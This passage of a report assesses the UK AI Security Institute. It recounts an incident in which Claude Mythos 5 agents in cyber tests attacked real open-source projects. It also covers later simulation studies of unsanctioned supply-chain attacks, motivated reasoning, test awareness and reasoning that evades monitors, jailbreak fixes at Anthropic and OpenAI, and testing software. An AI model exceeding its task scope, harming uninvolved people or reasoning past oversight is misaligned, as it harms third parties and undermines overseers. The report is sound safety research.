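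AISI should have seen the risk earlier. Its study of cheating had already shown models ignoring the limits of cyber tasks. In April, it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

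AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. In several other incidents that companies disclosed in the same period, by contrast, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic reported four of these in tests built by an outside partner, and OpenAI reported one at the security company Irregular.

### Who was told, and what changed?

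AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before publication, which left the company little time to check the findings. Before publishing, AISI also told GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and asked METR for an independent review, which was still under way in late October.

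AISI blamed several of its own decisions in its report, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. That makes it hard to believe the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that this was a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

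- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring software watches each test as it runs, and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and check that the task has a solution within the rules.

The pause lasted about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that all three changes were in place and that most testing could resume. The NCSC had helped with the work. AISI called this only the first phase, and "most" implies that some tests remained on hold.

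### Was it only Mythos 5?

While the riskiest tests were on hold, AISI built a safer way to study the same behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios. Each was a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. The internet appeared to be available, but the tested model could reach nothing real because another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command. The researchers ran each scenario five times and recorded how far the tested model went towards attacking an outside software project.

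GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before a model could try this, so longer tests might have produced higher rates. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says the tests took place before Astra's public release, with its cyber classifiers off, so the rates describe what the model attempts, not what a customer would see.

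The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked the most unsanctioned actions from Astra in early testing. Astra took such actions in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In July, AISI had told agents which networks they could attack but not what they could do on the internet. A clearer instruction might therefore have prevented much of the incident, though probably not all of it.

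Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the same test for eight models. The table lists each developer's models from oldest to newest.

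| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but it might if attacking were easier. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task.

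The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models did so far more often, and may have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change. AISI says it cannot tell, which seems right on this evidence.

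Astra raises the opposite problem, because a model that concludes nothing is real may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. But in July, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

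### Why did Mythos 5 do it?

AISI's first explanation, in August, was that the agents were persistently pursuing a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up had made the task harder by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had the information it needed.

For the October study, Järviniemi and colleagues re-examined the worst run. On long tasks, an agent regularly replaces its history with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

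With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt someone. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

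Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. The errors Järviniemi and colleagues identified all favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but could not test this because they lacked details of Anthropic's training.

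The finding matters for companies that rely on monitors that read a model's reasoning. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### Did the incident cost AISI access?

The incident damaged AISI's claim to be a safe place for unreleased models. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off relies on the tester to contain it, and AISI failed to do so for three days. Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", and Country News saw the incident as evidence that safeguards around agent testing are generally lax. The seven security risks of outside testing in the RUSI paper all concern people who steal, leak or misuse something, whereas in this case the model itself did the damage.

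AISI explained its mistakes within a week and gave figures for each company's model. British law did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to publish anything similar. Both companies had disclosed incidents of their own, but AISI could also run the same test on rival companies' models and publish the comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's October study, after the two organisations had shared their findings. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

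No developer or government has publicly cited the incident as a reason to withhold a particular model from AISI. OpenAI announced a review of how outsiders test its models, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, but said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration. It then gave AISI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with their cyber safeguards turned off. The US official who defended the September request to hold models back talked about securing American systems first and did not mention AISI's safety record.

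Anthropic came closest to citing the incident. It paused some outside cyber evaluations as a result, but has not publicly linked that pause to its decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. AISI's own pause would have ruled out its riskiest cyber tests of the model anyway. Anthropic eventually provided access. For the October study, AISI tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber classifiers off and could read their full reasoning.

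## Did developers change anything because of its findings?

Anthropic and OpenAI repaired their safeguards in 2025 after AISI found ways round them, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defences. These are the best-documented cases of AISI changing what a developer did. No public evidence shows that AISI's findings have delayed, narrowed or stopped a release.

### How well do safeguards hold up?

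AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. In its first published results, from May 2024, it called all the tested models "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" (quoted in Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). AISI again reported vulnerabilities in every system in its Trends Report 19 months later. By the spring of 2026, it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

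Some safeguards have become much harder to defeat. In the Trends Report's comparison of two models released six months apart, AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards. Two models can't represent the whole industry, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the level of protection depended on the developer and the type of misuse.

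A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. If an expert needs a whole day to get past it, most people with bad intentions will give up, and the company has time to notice the attempts and close the account.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a system's safeguards may soon be a poor measure of its security. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (single methods that work for many different harmful requests) against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can use computing time in place of their own work. But automated attacks tend to need many attempts, and each one gives the company another chance to spot the attacker.

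Refusals and filters do little to protect open-weight models, so their developers need other methods. In October 2026 AISI reported that one such method, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, was effective for biological models that work with proteins. It warned that further training might undo the protection.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI repaired

Most of the evidence of fixes comes from two developers' own accounts. Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, both on 12 September 2025.

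| Developer | Found by | Weakness | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | Misleading text could stop the filters from noticing harmful content | Patched the flaws |
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | A universal jailbreak avoided the usual detection methods | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | The filters missed disguised requests | Improved its detection systems |
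| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | Attacks designed for Anthropic's own defences revealed blind spots | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | Automated software turned a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |
| OpenAI | AISI | Universal jailbreaks got past the monitoring system | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against these attacks |
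| OpenAI | AISI | Faults in the product's set-up let harmful material through unchecked | Corrected the set-up |

Anthropic repaired its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. It gave both institutes several early versions to attack before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences. Anthropic also showed them design documents, known weaknesses and the scores its filters gave to each message. The teams were in touch every day at critical stages.

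The redesign is the most impressive item on Anthropic's list. A company can often patch a single flaw with little work, while restructuring a system takes engineers away from other projects, so Anthropic probably thought the testers had found a serious problem. But it did not date any of the repairs or say which institute had found which flaw. It also wrote that the testers had found weaknesses "both before and after deployment", so some of the flaws were in products that customers were already using.

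In its account, OpenAI credits AISI more clearly. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

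AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its filters. OpenAI did not claim to have fixed everything AISI reported.

OpenAI also gave AISI models without some of their usual protections, let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitors, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. As a result, AISI found some failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find.

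According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that got past the whole system, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, because AISI retested the defences after OpenAI changed them.

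AISI did not publish a detailed account of its own. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that welcomes the companies' posts and refers readers to them. AISI would presumably have objected if OpenAI had misreported its view, but outsiders have only the companies' descriptions of what was wrong and what they fixed.

### How many weaknesses have companies fixed?

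Ministers have claimed more fixes than the companies have described. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. He gave no figure or example. The UK government had already announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI was helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

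Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-release tests, citing the science department's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). But the report's review of AISI's performance contains no such count. It lists AISI's staff, the models it had tested, £240 million in continued investment and "access agreements with the major frontier developers", though the department did not explain what those agreements guaranteed.

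DSIT also had no statistical measure of whether AISI was making models safer. It counted AISI's work towards an outcome called "technology you can trust", and its only indicator for that outcome was the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online.

The figure of "dozens" is still plausible. OpenAI alone received more than a dozen reports in about four months, and Anthropic described several kinds of weakness, some covering more than one flaw.

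A joint exercise on AI agents produced a far larger number. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it found 62,000 vulnerabilities. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that these came from 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models, so about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Raconteur calls the results "harmful behaviours", which is more accurate than "vulnerabilities" because many of the successful attempts probably exploited the same flaw. Outsiders cannot match any of the results to a repair without knowing which models were involved.

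### Changes to model behaviour and outside testing

AISI's work on misaligned behaviour is harder to link to specific changes. For example, AISI found frequent refusals in a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and the released model needlessly refused requests somewhat less often. But AISI received that snapshot in the same month as the release, so the improvement may have come from training that Anthropic had already planned.

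It is also unclear whether AISI's findings led Anthropic to correct the behaviour behind Mythos 5's attacks on outside software projects. Later Claude models almost never attempted such attacks in AISI's simulations, perhaps because they recognised the test. Anthropic had a strong reason to correct the behaviour after AISI's incident, but it had also found Claude models gaining access to real systems in other tests.

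AISI's own mistakes had a clearer effect. The July incident led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber evaluations and OpenAI to announce a review of outside testing.

### Has AISI ever changed a release?

No developer, minister or AISI publication has publicly identified a model that a company delayed, restricted or cancelled because of AISI's findings. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's work as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example.

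Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the most likely example of a developer changing something because of AISI's findings. AISI's cyber results supported the case for caution, but Anthropic's own tests had also shown how good the model was at hacking, and the company has not credited AISI with the decision.

AISI's most alarming capability result, GPT-6.2 Astra solving Zero Energy, did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model that same month with safeguards in place. The result only confirmed OpenAI's own risk rating, so the decision depended on whether the company trusted its safeguards.

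The US government's export-control directive of June 2026 had a much more visible effect than AISI's findings. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 to an alleged jailbreak that was limited to hacking. AISI regularly finds weaknesses of this kind, but it can only tell the company and hope it fixes them.

AISI may have had more effect than the public record shows. A company that postponed a launch by a few days to fix a flaw would have little reason to announce the delay, and Narayan's statement that companies fixed vulnerabilities before release is consistent with short delays. A company that fixed a flaw before the planned launch date would not need to delay.

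### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The government has also tried to change how companies make decisions about safety, starting before AISI existed. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October 2023, which it published as *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The letter covered nine areas, including testing models, protecting their parameters and providing ways to report vulnerabilities.

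Companies made firmer promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Britain hosted with South Korea. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out what level of risk from a model's dangerous abilities the company would find intolerable, how it will test for that risk and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

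The Seoul commitments probably mattered more to companies that had not yet published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, Anthropic as early as September 2023 and Google DeepMind only days before the summit. For them, Seoul mostly turned an existing practice into a public promise. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the last weeks before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. The deadline very likely had some influence on this.

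The ministers and officials who negotiated the commitments deserve most of the credit, not AISI's testers. AISI played a more practical role by calling for submissions in September 2024 to an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on how to design and implement frameworks.

Under a framework, the company still sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and they leave a lot of room for interpretation, as the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

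### Safety cases and technical best practice

AISI has put a good deal of work into safety cases, which it defines as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have used similar documents for decades. The writer starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model will not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, then divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Readers can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on and look for gaps.

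In November 2024 AISI published a template for the simplest kind of safety case, an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. AISI used hacking as its example. Two years later, OpenAI could not have made that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will prevent misuse. AISI published an example of such an argument, called a safety case, in May 2025. It requires evidence of how hard the safeguards are to defeat, which AISI's testers measure. A safety case also makes the developer's reasoning easier to challenge. If a company's case depends on an attack taking a skilled person several days, and AISI finds one in an afternoon, the company has to improve the safeguard or change the argument.

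It is unclear how much developers have taken from this work. In February 2025 AISI presented papers on how safety cases could help companies carry out the plans in their frameworks. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview resembles a safety case in that it sets out the company's reasoning for outside reviewers to examine. But Anthropic could have taken the idea from older industries or developed it on its own.

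AISI published its latest proposals on 12 October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper describes new challenges for frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need and how AISI plans to develop those practices with industry and others. Much of that work lies ahead, and developers have had less than two months to respond. The proposals could matter more if governments adopt Burnham's suggestion that independent experts check how companies manage risk, because the experts would need an agreed standard to check against.

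### Would companies have made the repairs anyway?

Both companies were already trying to stop people from misusing their models. Anthropic had built its classifiers before AISI attacked them, and OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. AISI therefore cannot take credit for the fact that these defences exist, and its influence on them depends on whether it found flaws that the companies would otherwise have missed.

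AISI's findings probably did lead developers to make changes. CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site, said the vulnerabilities that the two companies described were previously undiscovered. OpenAI was paying for a lot of other testing and still found more than a dozen of AISI's reports worth assessing. However, AISI found some of the vulnerabilities only because it had information that attackers lack. Fixing a flaw that nobody else was likely to find still makes a system safer, but by less.

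Outsiders cannot separate AISI's contribution to Anthropic's repairs from that of the US institute, CAISI, which might have found the same flaws alone. According to its parent body, NIST, the US institute announced in 2024 that it would give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements in close collaboration with AISI. After the companies published their accounts in 2025, NIST attributed the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with" AISI.

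OpenAI credited AISI with work on biological misuse and CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems an agent was using. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI can fairly claim credit for the fixes for biological misuse, but CAISI's success shows that OpenAI would have had a capable government tester without AISI.

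Private testers are another alternative to AISI. In *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic lists AISI, CAISI and METR as outside evaluators, and it also pays members of the public who report flaws. AI Frontiers describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that anyone could look up. A developer with defences that weak does not need a government institute to find the flaws. AISI is harder to replace when the defences are strong and testing them requires both rare skills and confidential information.

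AISI argued in 2024 that state testers have a further advantage because they can use national security information that private companies lack. Anthropic agreed, and praised the institutes' expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers might behave. This is a good reason to prefer a government tester to a private one, though it applies equally to CAISI.

The companies also had reasons to present the collaboration as a success. They published their accounts on the same day, and neither described a weakness it had decided not to fix. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", which is true, and that trust also helps its business. But publicity does not explain how much work the companies did. A company that only wanted a government's name in its system card could have given AISI a few days with a finished model. OpenAI built special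 versions of its systems for AISI and met its testers for months, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its defences.

AISI's work most likely led both companies to fix serious weaknesses sooner and more thoroughly than they would have alone. Their own staff, CAISI or a member of the public might eventually have found many of the same flaws, but someone who wanted to exploit them might have found them too.

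## Who uses its open-source testing software?

AISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but it can influence how companies test by giving away its software. Its main testing program, Inspect, has been free and open source since spring 2024. The American institute CAISI and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research use it to run their tests. Anthropic checks new Claude models with a tool built on Inspect.

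### Why give it away?

AISI developed Inspect for its own tests, so releasing it took relatively little extra work. In June 2026 AISI said that every team attempting serious evaluation had been building much of the same supporting software from scratch, and that it wanted to spare them that work. AISI also benefits from the release, since more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by then.

Shared software can also affect companies that are not bound by law. A company that uses the same program as an outside tester can run the same tests on its own computers, even on a model it does not want to hand over. Without a shared program, someone has to rewrite the tests first, which Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* calls "quite painful".

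Shared software also spreads testing habits. Inspect makes it easy to repeat a task, limit its cost and keep a full record. If most testers do these things, a company that publishes only a final score may look careless. A technical standard can become established this way without legislation. Apollo Research saw Inspect as the obvious "Schelling point" for the field, meaning an option people choose because they expect others to choose it.

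### How a test works

The online manual for AISI's Inspect software describes a test as having three parts. The dataset contains the tasks and their correct answers, the solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer marks it. Inspect saves a log of what happened.

A tester who wants to know how well a model can hack might use a dataset of four capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge has instructions for the model, some files and the hidden text the model has to find. Running each challenge five times would make 20 runs.

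The solver lets the model work as an agent, running its commands in a sandbox until it submits an answer. The tester allows three answers per run and stops any run that reaches 30 messages.

The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden text. Suppose the model attempts each of four challenges five times, and succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. It has succeeded in 10 of 20 runs, or 50%. The tester could also report 75%, because the model solved three of the four challenges at least once. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one is reported. With only four challenges, the 50% has a standard error of about 24 percentage points, so a serious test would need many more challenges.

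A colleague then reads the log of the fourth challenge and sees that the model kept calling a program that the tester had forgotten to install. The tester installs it and repeats those five runs. The model succeeds twice, which raises its score to 12 out of 20, or 60%. An outsider with the log could have found the same mistake without relying on the tester's summary.

Answers written in ordinary prose are harder to grade. Inspect can use an AI model to grade them, and this is the same model being tested unless the tester chooses another.

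### What AISI and its partners have added

In November 2024 AISI launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, so that researchers would not each have to write their own version of the same public tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and hacking, which AISI had worked on with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection now has more than 200 tests.

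Testing agents poses a safety problem because the model writes commands that a real computer runs. AISI found that existing sandboxes, the isolated environments where these commands run, were often too restrictive. Some, for example, let an agent run Python code but not use files or the internet. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, offers three kinds of sandbox. One is simple to start with, another can imitate more complex systems, and the strongest uses separate virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Testers still have to decide what an agent may reach, including whether it can use the internet, a decision that AISI's own staff made badly in July 2026.

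Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the nonprofit Meridian Labs, helps testers find out why a model passed or failed. Its "scanners" search thousands of logs for signs that a model refused a task, suspected it was being tested or called a tool that was not there. A scan for missing tools would have caught the missing program in the example above. Many scanners use an AI model to judge the logs, so AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* tells users to compare a sample of the results with human judgements.

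Some logs are now too long for anyone to read in full. Transect, released in October 2026, divides a run into phases and puts them on a timeline, with links back to the original text. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to develop hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed this. AI models produce the timeline's labels, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that several models can agree on a label and still be wrong.

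The other late addition, optstop, stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough or no longer changing. It is more cautious about stopping when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since one rare success may be what the tester is looking for. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method, reports that in a test of 200 tasks with ten runs each, it avoided between 1,140 and 1,940 of the 2,000 planned runs (57% to 97%). AISI's *Optimal stopping* says the scores were unaffected, but the trials used public question sets. A test like Zero Energy, with only twelve runs of the newest model, has far fewer runs to cut.

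Besides these programs, a team that wants to do what AISI does needs computers for large models, a secure place for researchers to work, and a way to track what they send to AI companies and what it costs. AISI published its methods for all of this, with code where it could, in the Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026. Its five parts are Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. AISI suggested that other organisations could use the playbook to build "their own AISI".

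### Governments and independent evaluators

The best evidence that people rely on Inspect comes from users' own accounts. NIST, CAISI's parent body, calls Inspect the framework that CAISI "uses to run evaluations". CAISI also used Inspect to build a cheating detector, because it had too many logs to check by hand. Several AI models read each log and rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that the tested model cheated. CAISI then combines the ratings.

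In September 2026, the White House wanted American tests to come before British ones. CAISI was the obvious body to run the American tests, and if it did, it probably used British software.

AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect too, but does not name them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention several national institutes. Without statements from the institutes, it is hard to tell whether they depend on Inspect or have only tried it.

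Apollo Research gave up its own software after a three-month trial and decided to build all its new tests on Inspect. It expected to lose some control over design and to wait longer for new features, but was impressed by how quickly AISI's developers responded. Google later named Apollo as one of its private testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI's software may therefore have helped test a model that AISI did not receive until after release.

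METR used to run its tests on Vivaria, a program it developed in 2023, but now recommends Inspect for new projects. It has built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code. A METR engineer quoted by AISI called Inspect "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations.

The move also let METR check how much the choice of software affects a result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the length of task, in human working time, that each model had an even chance of completing. These are its results for the same set of tasks in both programs:

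| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Much of the variation is noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because the prompts and tools around the model differed. On a newer set of tasks, the three models METR compared scored almost the same in both programs.

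METR's measurements support AISI's claim that AI is improving faster than before, but METR now uses AISI's software, Inspect, so a fault in it could in principle mislead both organisations. METR's comparison makes it unlikely that the software explains their agreement.

### Companies and academics

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has the clearest connection to Inspect. In October 2025 it released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to put another through simulated situations and a third to judge how the tested model behaved. The Decoder reported that Petri was based on Inspect. Anthropic says it has used Petri, which it designed itself, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

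AISI in turn made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team. AISI therefore helps develop a tool that Anthropic can use on any of its models, including those it doesn't share with AISI. If Anthropic kept to its usual practice, it used Petri on Mythos 5.1, which it had withheld from AISI.

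There is little evidence on whether other developers use the software. The Decoder reported that a collaboration between Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri, but one joint exercise does not show that OpenAI relies on it. Inspect can run models from OpenAI, Google and many other companies, but that shows only that testers want to test those models.

Academic use is probably wide but hard to measure. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, helped create Inspect Evals, and Apollo described Inspect as the default for many independent researchers. Outside groups such as Transluce and Fulcrum Research have made add-ons that AISI lists. The number of contributors is a poor measure of how many researchers depend on Inspect, because a contributor may have fixed one error and never used it again.

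### What the software cannot do

A developer can use Inspect without accepting any of AISI's conclusions. The company chooses the tasks, the scorer and the score it considers dangerous, and can keep the log private. Anthropic, for example, built Petri on Inspect but decided for itself which behaviour to look for and what to do about the results. Inspect has helped standardise how people run tests, but it has not produced a common standard for when a model is safe to release.

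Sharing the tests themselves creates another problem, because public answers may be in a model's training data, or the model may look them up online. Written solutions exist for Cybench, a public hacking test that CAISI uses. AISI therefore has good reason to keep its most important tests private, but companies cannot adopt tests they have never seen, which limits how far AISI's own tests can become a standard.

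Widely used software can also spread errors. AISI's list of recent changes to Inspect includes a fix for a fault that cut off some long answers from Google's Gemini models. A fault like that could make one company's models look weaker in everyone's tests. But having many users also means that more people can notice errors.

Testers who use free software still need a model to test and computers to run it on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that testers who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and access to models were never more than partly independent. AISI is much richer than most of these projects, but it had a similar problem with Mythos 5.1, for which it had the software and the tests but not the model.

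AISI also no longer controls all the software. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and worked at AISI in 2024, founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect with AISI. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the test collection and accepts code only from people it has approved, according to its *Inspect Evals*. These arrangements would help the tools outlast a policy change or budget cut at AISI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about open-source software, but adds that tools give only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

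Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for both companies and public bodies if the government keeps supporting it, which would give AISI a lasting role in shaping the field. This is plausible because many testers already use Inspect. But AISI would have to keep contributing to hold that role, because other people can now develop the software without it.

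## What have its research grants achieved?

AISI also pays researchers outside government to work on problems it considers important. Since 2024 it has announced three grant programmes worth about £36 million in total, although companies, charities and other governments supplied part of the money. The largest has begun to produce results, but no frontier developer has publicly credited an AISI grant with changing how it trains or releases a model.

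### The three programmes

| Programme | Opened | Total | Size of each grant | Projects announced | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million (first phase) | Up to £200,000 | 20, in April 2025 | Planned, but none announced |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | None | None announced |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60, in February 2026 | Promised for summer 2026, then called "unlikely" that year |

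The Systemic Safety Grants focused on the hospitals, courts, networks and workplaces that use AI. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* set out the aim of finding safety measures "beyond the models". According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, ministers had earmarked £8.5 million for the scheme, and £4 million of that went to the first phase. More than 300 teams applied. Outside reviewers and an expert panel narrowed down the applications, and AISI made the final choice.

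AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the grant winners. A Nottingham project was to develop ways of investigating AI accidents, and an Oxford project was to test and certify agents that operate a computer. A frontier developer could use the Oxford work, but most of the projects were meant for regulators, employers and public services. The projects had 12 months, so they should have finished around April 2026. AISI has not published an overview of their findings on its blog.

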